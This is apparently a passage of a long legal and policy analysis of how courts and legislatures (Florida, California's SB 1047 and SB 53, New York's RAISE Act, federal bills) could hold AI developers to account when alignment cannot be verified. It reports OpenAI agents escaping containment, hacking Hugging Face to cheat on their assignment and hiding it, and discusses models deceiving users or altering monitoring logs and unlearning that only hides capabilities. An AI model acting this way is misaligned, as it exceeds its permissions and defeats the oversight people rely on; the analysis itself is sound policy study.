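Strict liability also depends on the defendant's ability to pay. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed against leading developers in November 2026, says Anthropic told prospective investors that month that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Once a loss is large enough to bankrupt a developer, the developer has little more reason to prevent a far larger one.

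### When a whole industry does too little

Standards tied to industry practice may demand little proof if no developer can verify alignment. The customary level of care could be a few behavioural tests and a published report, and a defendant could truthfully say that it did as much as its competitors. Custom can also discourage research. The first company to invent a reliable test for deception would have to use it, pay for it and perhaps withhold a profitable model because of it, while a company without the test could keep citing normal practice.

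A defendant can be negligent even if it followed industry custom. In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast forecasts that would have sent a prudent master to shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Few tug owners supplied them at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand still held the tugs' owner liable. He wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

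A Washington court applied similar reasoning to medicine in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because the disease is rare at that age. The court found two ophthalmologists negligent for following this custom with a patient who lost much of her sight. It reasoned that the pressure test was simple, cheap and harmless.

In both cases, the court could point to a device that already existed, a radio for the tug owner and a pressure gauge for the eye doctor. *The T.J. Hooper* would therefore help a plaintiff whose developer skipped an available precaution, such as recording calls, limiting payments or giving outside testers more access, even if every competitor skipped it too. It would help much less if the plaintiff complained that the developer failed to verify alignment, because no test for hidden goals exists and a court can't create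 one by finding the developer negligent.

### Florida's request for a court order

Lawyers have begun suing frontier developers under general law. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The suit has ten counts, including negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and violation of the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Pleading several standards at once is normal, and it protects the state if a court decides, for instance, that ChatGPT isn't a product.

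The parties first fought over which court should hear the case. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved it to federal court because the complaint referred to a federal law on children's privacy. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

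On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, an order that would bind OpenAI while the case continued. He wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and bar the company from misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate the product is. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion cites as evidence the Hugging Face breach, an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempted hacks of US government websites. In the motion, Uthmeier also relies on the defendants' own calls for regulation, arguing that they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

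An injunction on these terms would turn a lawsuit about past harm into a system of approval before development. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) quotes the motion's phrase "third-party approved safety guardrails". If the guardrails are controls such as limits on what an agent can reach over a network, an outside engineer could inspect them, and the order might work much like a safety case. If the third party must confirm that a model will not misbehave, nobody could honestly give the approval, and the order would become a ban on new models. The demand about misrepresentation is easier to apply, because a court can compare OpenAI's statements with what the company knew.

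*Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that AI safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves" and that policy should cover the whole industry. It also reports that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards and "alignment improvements". Florida can use the pause as evidence that OpenAI recognised the danger, while OpenAI can use it as evidence of care. The motion was awaiting a decision at the end of September.

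### The Public Citizen suit

The nonprofits' complaint goes further and seeks a court order to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed it on November 12, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court.

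Irreplaceable Education Fund and its partners rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets a court order a company to stop them. They do not have to prove negligence. They allege that the companies they are suing do not fully understand their own systems and know that no reliable method exists to control them. The plaintiffs present the lack of a reliable method as the reason to stop development, whereas in a negligence case it tends to protect a developer that has run every test.

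The technical part of that allegation is strong because the developers' own research supports much of it, but the legal part is less certain. An executive's warning that future AI could be catastrophic shows awareness of a risk, but not that a present business practice is unlawful or unfair. Private plaintiffs under this law must also have lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an advocacy group can sometimes meet this requirement by showing it diverted resources to counter the practice, which may be the nonprofits' best route.

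A judge who ruled for them would need to decide what would end the order. If the companies had to prove that they could reliably control their models, the order could last indefinitely. If they only had to adopt specified safeguards, the judge would have to write a technical standard that legislators have not yet agreed on. The suit was still at the complaint stage in mid-November. California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so no response was due before mid-December.

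### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has taken a narrower approach. On September 30, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC then sent each company a 50-page demand for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

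The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its long-standing advertising policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The developer therefore has to justify what it chose to say, rather than prove that its model is aligned. If the developer of the accounts model advertised that the model "will never deceive you", it would break the rule as soon as the advertisement appeared, because no set of tests could support that promise. It would have a sound basis for saying that the model had passed 3,000 specified trials, if that was true.

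The approach works well when tests support only modest claims, because the agency can compare what a company said with the evidence it had, without having to determine what the model is disposed to do. But it also gives developers a reason to say less, since a developer that promises nothing about deception has no claim to substantiate. The agency could still try to show that releasing the model was unfair, which would require proving that the release caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits.

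On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could be very costly and force it to change the design of its models. In late October, the agency was still gathering evidence and planned to send demands to more organisations.

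## What happened when California and New York asked developers for assurance of safety?

The FTC can question a company about claims it has already made, but a bill that California's legislature considered in 2024 would have applied before a developer began training a model. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly ten times as many as the most advanced models of the time had used. It targeted models with a "hazardous capability", meaning that someone could use the model to cause a disaster that would be significantly harder to cause without it. The listed disasters were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or crimes a model committed on its own, and threats of similar severity.

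### Who made the safety determination

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), left the main judgement to the developer. Before training, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which required it to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. It also had to allow for later changes to the model, including further training by outside experts trying to bring out the capability.

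A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons to a new state office, under penalty of perjury, and was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties. A developer that could not make it could still train the model, but first had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol. The bill barred training only if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. After training the model, the developer had to test it and could then make the determination.

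Critics often described this as a licence that developers had to earn. On August 9, 2024, the state chamber of commerce still wrote that developers had to "make a positive safety determination before initiating training" (CalChamber, 2024). The February text had only required developers to find out whether they could make that determination, and by August the legislature had removed it.

The removal began on April 16, when amendments to the renamed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) turned the determination into a "limited duty exemption". The test stayed the same, but "shall" became "may", so a developer could ignore the exemption, accept the other duties, and train its model under the safeguards. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* was therefore wrong to object that the exemption would make developers "guarantee"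 that nobody could misuse their models.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes a better-known objection from CalChamber. CalChamber argued that developers faced a "perpetual catch-22" because they had to test a model to qualify for the exemption but could not train the model until it qualified. The objection was wrong for the same reason, but the committee agreed that asking developers to assess a model "before it exists" was confusing.

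### Why a capability is hard to exclude in advance

Developers can forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text, but much less well whether it will be able to plan a cyberattack. SB 1047 would have let a developer skip the harder forecast and claim the exemption if it expected the new model to score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". That would have helped a company building a large but mediocre model, but not one trying to build the most capable model in the world, which was the kind of company the bill was mainly about.

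Modifications by other people made the task harder still. The version before the Assembly committee in June made the original developer responsible for copies that others had trained further, up to a limit of roughly 3 × 10^25 operations in the committee's amended text. That is nearly a third of the computation that brought a model under the bill. The committee compared this limit with figures for OpenAI's models. Leaked specifications suggested that GPT-4 had learned from about 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text). OpenAI said that further training on 50 to 100 examples was enough to begin changing a model's behaviour. That is roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of the GPT-4 figure. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across so wide a range of changes.

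### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

By early June, the exemption required "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked a hazardous capability. The committee then deleted the exemption, reasoning that a bill based on the danger of very large models should not fully exempt some of them. The bill then required every covered developer to give reasonable assurance. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argued that deleting the exemption made the bill more costly without improving safety.

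| Version (2024) | Operative words | What the developer needed before training |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | "Positive safety determination" | A decision on whether it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability; if not, safeguards and a protocol |
| April 16 | "Limited duty exemption" | The same test if it wanted the exemption; otherwise safeguards and a protocol |
| June 5 | Exemption on "reasonable assurance" | Reasonable assurance that the model would lack a hazardous capability, or safeguards and a protocol |
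| June 18 (committee amendments) | "Reasonable assurance", no exemption | A protocol giving reasonable assurance that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| August (as passed) | "Reasonable care" | A protocol whose measures, if carried out, would meet a duty of reasonable care to avoid producing such a model |

The June texts defined the new term, reasonable assurance, only by stating that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". On paper, that answers the charge that the bill demanded impossible certainty, but the definition did not set a minimum level of certainty.

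The model would have determined whether a developer could honestly reach the high level of confidence that auditors mean by the phrase. If a model repeatedly failed at simplified versions of the steps in making a weapon, even with expert help, the developer would have had decent evidence that it could not enable someone to make the weapon. If the model succeeded, the developer would have needed to show that its safeguards would withstand attack, or that the model would not do harm on its own initiative. Testing can't establish the second, because it is a claim about the model's disposition. So the critics were wrong about what the bill demanded in 2024, but their criticism would have become more accurate as models improved.

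In August, Wiener changed the standard again, this time to "reasonable care". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, had sponsored the bill with Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The fund's policy counsel, Calvin, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the new standard was a better fit because models can behave unexpectedly and developers could not foresee every harm. The amendments also dropped the perjury penalty and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Developers now had to record their tests before release rather than specify them before training, because testing often changes as it goes along.

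The text the legislature passed listed four factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, all of them about process: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated the risks. From 2026, an outside auditor would have reviewed compliance every year, reporting mainly on the steps the developer had taken to comply and on its internal controls.

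One provision still depended on the model itself, barring a developer from releasing it if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Earlier versions had told developers to "refrain" from such a release, which the Assembly committee thought arguably required only their best effort, but the final version plainly prohibited it. Developers would not have had to prove a model harmless, but a court would have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable when nobody could measure the risk well.

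### What the experts claimed about the science

The bill's scientific supporters did not say that tests could prove a model safe. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" and noted that it relied on companies' own assessments of risk and required no government permission. They argued that the risks were probable and serious enough to make testing and precautions necessary, an argument that holds even if the tests are poor.

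In a September letter, employees of leading AI companies called it "feasible and appropriate" for developers to test whether the most powerful models can cause severe harms, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). It was feasible to show that a model could cause harm, but much less feasible to show that it couldn't or wouldn't.

Researchers from seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford signed a statement against the bill that criticised the "unscientific nature" of AI risk forecasting and capability assessment. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that developers could not predict every use of their models. Representative Zoe Lofgren objected in an August 7 letter that the bill made companies follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. The February text had told developers to implement all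 such guidance, but since June the bill had only required them to "consider" it.

Twelve days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), both California Democrats in Congress, made the broadest scientific argument against the bill. They called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and said that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out SB 1047 were "significantly underdeveloped". They concluded that there was not enough evidence for such a restrictive law.

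Lofgren and Eshoo's premise was right, and the detection failures that researchers have reported since then support it. Their conclusion follows less easily, because a duty of reasonable care requires little of developers where the science is weak. Their argument was stronger against the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, because a careful developer could still have no good way of knowing whether it was complying. They acknowledged that the August amendments had improved the bill.

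Anthropic was concerned mainly with when the state could act. In a July 23 letter, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Guide to SB 1047* that the company was behind many of the August changes. Anthropic then wrote in a second letter that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. It still objected that the attorney general could seek a court order before any harm had occurred, calling this "a vector for overreach". Uncertainty about a model matters most in that situation, because a judge would have to decide what the model might do rather than what it had done.

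### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a rule for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He did not object that the bill demanded impossible proof, though he wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

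A law that satisfied these objections would be hard to write. A regulator can use a developer's records to check how much computation it used. But to regulate a system according to its actual risks, as Newsom suggested, the regulator would have to measure those risks, and so would rely more heavily on the immature science of evaluation than SB 1047 did. Newsom accepted that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that developers must adopt safety protocols. He convened a working group on frontier models, co-led by Li, which published its final report in June 2025.

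### SB 53 and the model that deceives its developer

Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on that report. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments, but the law does not require the model to pass any test. They must send the state summaries of the risks from using models inside the company.

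The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) says that a July draft of the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks. A developer can therefore comply while admitting that its tests cannot rule out deception. The committee proposed yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, to check whether developers followed their own protocols, but the final law doesn't include them.

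Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying it put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The "verify" part is fairly weak, because no outsider has to repeat a developer's tests or examine its model. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false or misleading statements (McGuireWoods, 2025), and the law protects employees who report dangers.

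Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One kind of incident is a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", a condition that Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes and that the July draft lacked. The law also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

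This is a practical way to write a rule about deception, because the developer only has to report what it found, not prove that a model is honest. But the definition is narrow. When the accounts model falsely tells a finance director that it has telephoned a supplier, the developer would not have to report it, because the model deceived a customer rather than its developer and the $40 million loss is far below the $1 billion threshold. If the model also altered the logs that its developer uses for monitoring, the developer would have to decide whether that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

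The July draft would have covered any loss of control that damaged property, but the final text requires death or bodily injury. The law might therefore not cover the 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents exploited Hugging Face's systems, unless the agents also deceived OpenAI in a way that met the catastrophic-risk condition.

The duty to report also depends on the developer noticing an incident. If a model successfully deceives its developer, the developer won't know there is anything to report, and a company that monitors its models closely will probably find more incidents than one that rarely checks.

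### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, between SB 1047's veto and SB 53's enactment. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. Like SB 1047, it required a written safety protocol and prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either through certain weapons or through a model's conduct that would be a crime if a person did it and that occurred without meaningful human intervention.

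The developer would have judged that risk first, because the act required no licence or approval before release. The attorney general could have challenged the judgement in court, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. For harms that a model might cause on its own, the court would have had to decide something close to whether the model was aligned. Evidence about the developer's controls would have helped, but behavioural tests could not have settled the question.

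Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The amended law drops the prohibition on deployment and instead requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred, a stricter deadline than California's. The law also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

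Both states therefore moved from a rule about how dangerous a model could be to rules about what its developer must disclose. Immature science was one reason, but so were lobbying and worries about innovation. Neither governor's decision amounts to a finding that the original rules were unworkable.

### The laws in 2026

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so developers did not have to file anything under it in 2026. California required large developers to have their frameworks in place from January 2026. Anthropic published one in December 2025 that covers sabotage by AI models and loss of control, as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page provides a way to submit incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

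In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards against misaligned behaviour. The group said OpenAI's published framework required these safeguards for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the framework required the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

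The attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, would have to interpret OpenAI's document to settle that argument, and perhaps examine evidence about the model's autonomy. Nobody would have to determine whether the model was aligned. That makes SB 53 easier to enforce than a rule about a model's dispositions, but a developer can also reduce its legal risk by writing a vaguer framework.

The federal government has tried to discourage state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. Several federal bills would override them if passed.

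California does not have to publish figures on incidents until 2027, when its Office of Emergency Services will begin releasing anonymised, combined figures each year. If the first summary lists no cases of models deceiving their developers, readers will not be able to tell whether there were none, developers failed to notice them, or developers decided that what they found did not meet the definition of an incident.

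## What do the federal bills of 2025 and 2026 expect a regulator to find out?

California and New York leave each developer to judge its own model and tell the state what it concluded. Several bills in Congress would give part of that judgement to federal officials, who would examine models before release, license their developers or keep some models off the market. None had become law by early December 2026. The bills differ widely in what an official would have to find out first.

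### The licensing hearings of 2023

In May 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Altman proposed a new agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence. He suggested testing, among other things, whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs. Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

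Altman's test concerns a capability, so a single successful escape in a sealed laboratory would show that a model has it. In July, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned the subcommittee that testing in general was far less developed for AI than for cars or aircraft. He said it was hard to detect all the bad behaviour a model was capable of without first releasing it widely, and he asked Congress to fund both a testing regime and research on measurement. At the same hearing, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for a kill switch that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself.

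That September, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework that would require developers of advanced models to get a licence. Most of its conditions concerned a developer's processes, such as whether it managed risks, tested models before release and reported incidents. An official could have checked these from records.

### Testing without a pass mark

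Two years later, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill does not require a licence, but developers would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a covered model without meeting those two duties, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

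The bill has no pass mark and does not make a developer wait for test results. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* overstated it as forcing developers to submit models for testing before sale. A developer that had joined the programme and answered every request could release a model that officials had just watched deceive its operators. Release therefore depends on a finding that the developer cooperated, which is easy to check.

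Officials testing models under the bill would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", including scheming and loss of control. The bill defines scheming as behaviour that deceives designers or operators, for example when a model hides its true objectives. Officials can record a case where they catch a model lying about what it did. Estimating how often models hide their objectives is harder, because officials would need to know what those objectives are, and no test reveals them.

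The definition of loss of control, by contrast, is too broad, because it covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. It would count the accounts model writing a report in pounds when told to use dollars. Nearly every model would have such an incident over enough use, so Congress would learn little from the figures unless officials also graded incidents by seriousness.

Even so, the bill fits the state of the science fairly well. Access to weights would close much of the gap between what outside checkers need and what developers now give them. The department would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements within 360 days, so Congress would see data before deciding whether to demand more. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the bill provides no new money. It also called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because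 of the penalties, although the department would get no formal power to regulate.

LegisLetter's page on S. 2938 lists the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, as the latest action. The bill's programme has reappeared, with the same name and in the same department, as one section of a much longer bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, according to a summary from her office.

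A bill by Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, would create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. Access alone doesn't require the board to reach a finding, but if it is to advise for or against a release, the 45 days limit what it can learn. Suppose it runs 100 copies of the accounts model continuously on tests that take one minute each. It completes about 6.5 million trials, and if the model passes them all, the 3/*n* rule puts the ceiling on its failure rate at about one in two million. If each test is instead a full day of bookkeeping, the board completes 4,500 trials, and passing them all puts the ceiling at about one in 1,500. Models now do tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and as those tasks get longer, the board can establish less in the same 45 days. Both ceilings hold only if the model cannot tell it is being tested.

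### What a kill switch can prove

Kennedy, a Republican, has proposed a bill to require a kill switch. To assess a kill switch, an official would mostly need to know about the equipment around a model rather than the model itself. For example, an inspector can order a drill, time how long the operator takes to cut an accounts model off from the bank, and repeat the drill without notice.

A drill does not cover every case in which someone might want to use the switch. A developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers once it has published the model's weights or an agent has copied itself there. And if the switch works by telling the model to stop, the official still has to find out whether the model will obey when the stakes are higher than in the drill. Legislators could avoid that last problem by requiring a switch that works without the model's cooperation, such as one that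 cuts power or revokes passwords.

Someone also has to decide to use the switch. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the agent breach behind the Hugging Face attack. Even a perfect switch would not have helped during that time, because OpenAI did not know about the breach.

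### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, cited that attack as one reason for their bill. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide the cheating. Sanders and Casar also pointed out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology got ahead of their safeguards.

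The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act announced it on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI while a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes rules. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The pause depends on facts that officials can check. It covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations and ends when the department has its full staff and has set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Training computation is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed in actual use, and the training time. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, would reach 10^25 operations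 in 29 days. An inspector could check those figures against purchase records, electricity use and logs. Nobody would need to prove a model safe to end the pause, though Congress could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to fund the department. An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), is even easier to check because it would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI.

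The permanent ban does not depend on verified alignment either, because it would apply to a superintelligent system however well its goals matched its developer's. Officials would instead have to establish that a system is superintelligent. Stan reports two alternative definitions: the system outperforms humans at most cognitive domains or tasks, or it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

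Testers can measure a model's performance once somebody has chosen the tasks and the people to compare it with. Suppose a model beats a typical bookkeeper on 80 of 100 accounting tasks and the best specialist on 30. It exceeds human performance on most tasks only if the comparison is with the bookkeeper. Today's best models might already qualify if they were compared with a typical adult doing written work.

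No direct test exists for the ability to destroy or disempower humanity. Testers can only examine component skills, such as hacking or designing a pathogen, and argue about whether together they amount to that ability. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a lawyer warned in 2025 that a ban defined by human extinction could take effect only after the harm, and recommended banning precisely defined precursor capabilities instead. Sanders and Casar partly avoid this objection because their definition concerns an ability, which a system could have before anyone comes to harm. They also ban precursors, but without the numerical limits that the lawyer admired in nuclear treaties.

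### Systems that someone could easily modify

Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covers a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" superhuman capabilities. Hawley and Blumenthal use the same words in their definition of superintelligence, but theirs is narrower because a system must combine human-level ability with long-term autonomy and the potential to change itself in ways that could escape control. Their definition also has less legal force, since their bill only requires the department to assess whether systems might become superintelligent and to propose ways to prevent it.

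If modifications didn't count, a developer could release a model just below the limit and let customers modify it to exceed the limit. But counting them would require officials to decide what a model could become after further training, with better tools, or in a team of many copies. Officials could show that a model qualifies by making the change themselves, but to show that it doesn't, they would have to rule out every easy modification, including ones that nobody has invented.

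A lawful model could therefore become unlawful without changing, if a researcher elsewhere found an easy way to improve it. Drafters could make the phrase workable by setting a budget. If "easily" meant one month's work by a skilled team with $1 million of computing power, the department could hire such a team and see how much it improved the model. If that team failed, another might still succeed, but the developer would know the test in advance.

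### Precursor traits and models already on sale

The bill as introduced defines a precursor as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed any of them, inside or outside a company. Five of the six appear below, with the evidence an official could gather.

| Precursor trait | What would show that a model has it | Could tests show that a model lacks it? |
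|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Records of research with and without the model | Only if the rule says how much faster is "greatly" |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | A trial in which people with the model do better than people without it | Partly, if well-supported testers fail even at simplified steps |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | One successful break-in on a practice network | Partly for a weak model, hardly at all for a strong one |
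| Deceiving humans | One false statement that a person believes | No |
| Modifying its own functions | One successful change to its own code or weights | Partly; controls can deny it the access, but the ability may remain |

The deception trait, which Roll Call describes as a capacity to deceive, shows the difficulty most clearly. Almost any current chatbot has that capacity, since a user can ask it to bluff in a card game or write a convincing lie for a character in a novel. If officials read the text literally, they can test for the trait easily, but the ban covers practically every useful language model. They might instead read it as covering only models that tend to deceive people against their developers' wishes, which would be much more reasonable, but then no one could confirm that a given model was outside the ban.

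Del Schlangen, in the libertarian magazine Reason (2026), argues that the bill would outlaw models that leading developers already use. His best evidence is that the sponsors, in announcing the bill, wrote that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. The bill lists both traits. Schlangen also cites a November estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's use in research and development. He accepts that people could debate whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers automating research.

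Schlangen's charge about the precursor ban is right on the wording he quotes. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is true of small ones but does not answer the charge. The sponsors may not see it as an objection, since they believe developers have already lost control of their strongest models. If they only want to stop future systems, they could exempt existing ones or set a minimum level for each trait.

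Defenders of bans on advanced AI have a more general reply, made before this bill, that the legal system routinely uses imprecise definitions and lets experts and courts settle the doubtful cases. American law gives them some support. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The department could therefore rely on expert opinion about whether a model speeds up research. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), however, courts have decided for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, so they might not accept the department's reading of "greatly".

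The reply works well for capabilities, where experts can examine a model's results and reach an informed view even if they disagree about the exact boundary. They have much less evidence when the question is whether a model has a hidden tendency to deceive. The prison terms also make imprecision more serious, because the US Constitution requires a criminal law to give fair notice of what it forbids. Schlangen notes that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A prosecutor could argue that a developer was reckless if it knew its tests couldn't rule out a banned trait and carried on anyway.

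### Removing a capability and approving a model

According to the sponsors' summary, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. To do so, it would have to determine that a model no longer has the capability.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger used methods meant to make models forget a set of facts, then retrained the models on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other facts from the set that were not included in the retraining. The methods had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it. A supervisor who only questioned the treated model would have concluded that the removal had worked. Retraining is a better check, but failing to bring the capability back would show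 only that one attempt failed.

Unauthorised hacking is especially hard to remove because a model uses the same skills to look for security flaws with the owner's permission as to break in without it. The department could demand that a developer remove those skills, which would also end the defensive work, or it could try to remove only the tendency to use them without permission. Nobody can confirm by testing that the tendency is gone. Limits on which computers the model can reach would be easier to inspect.

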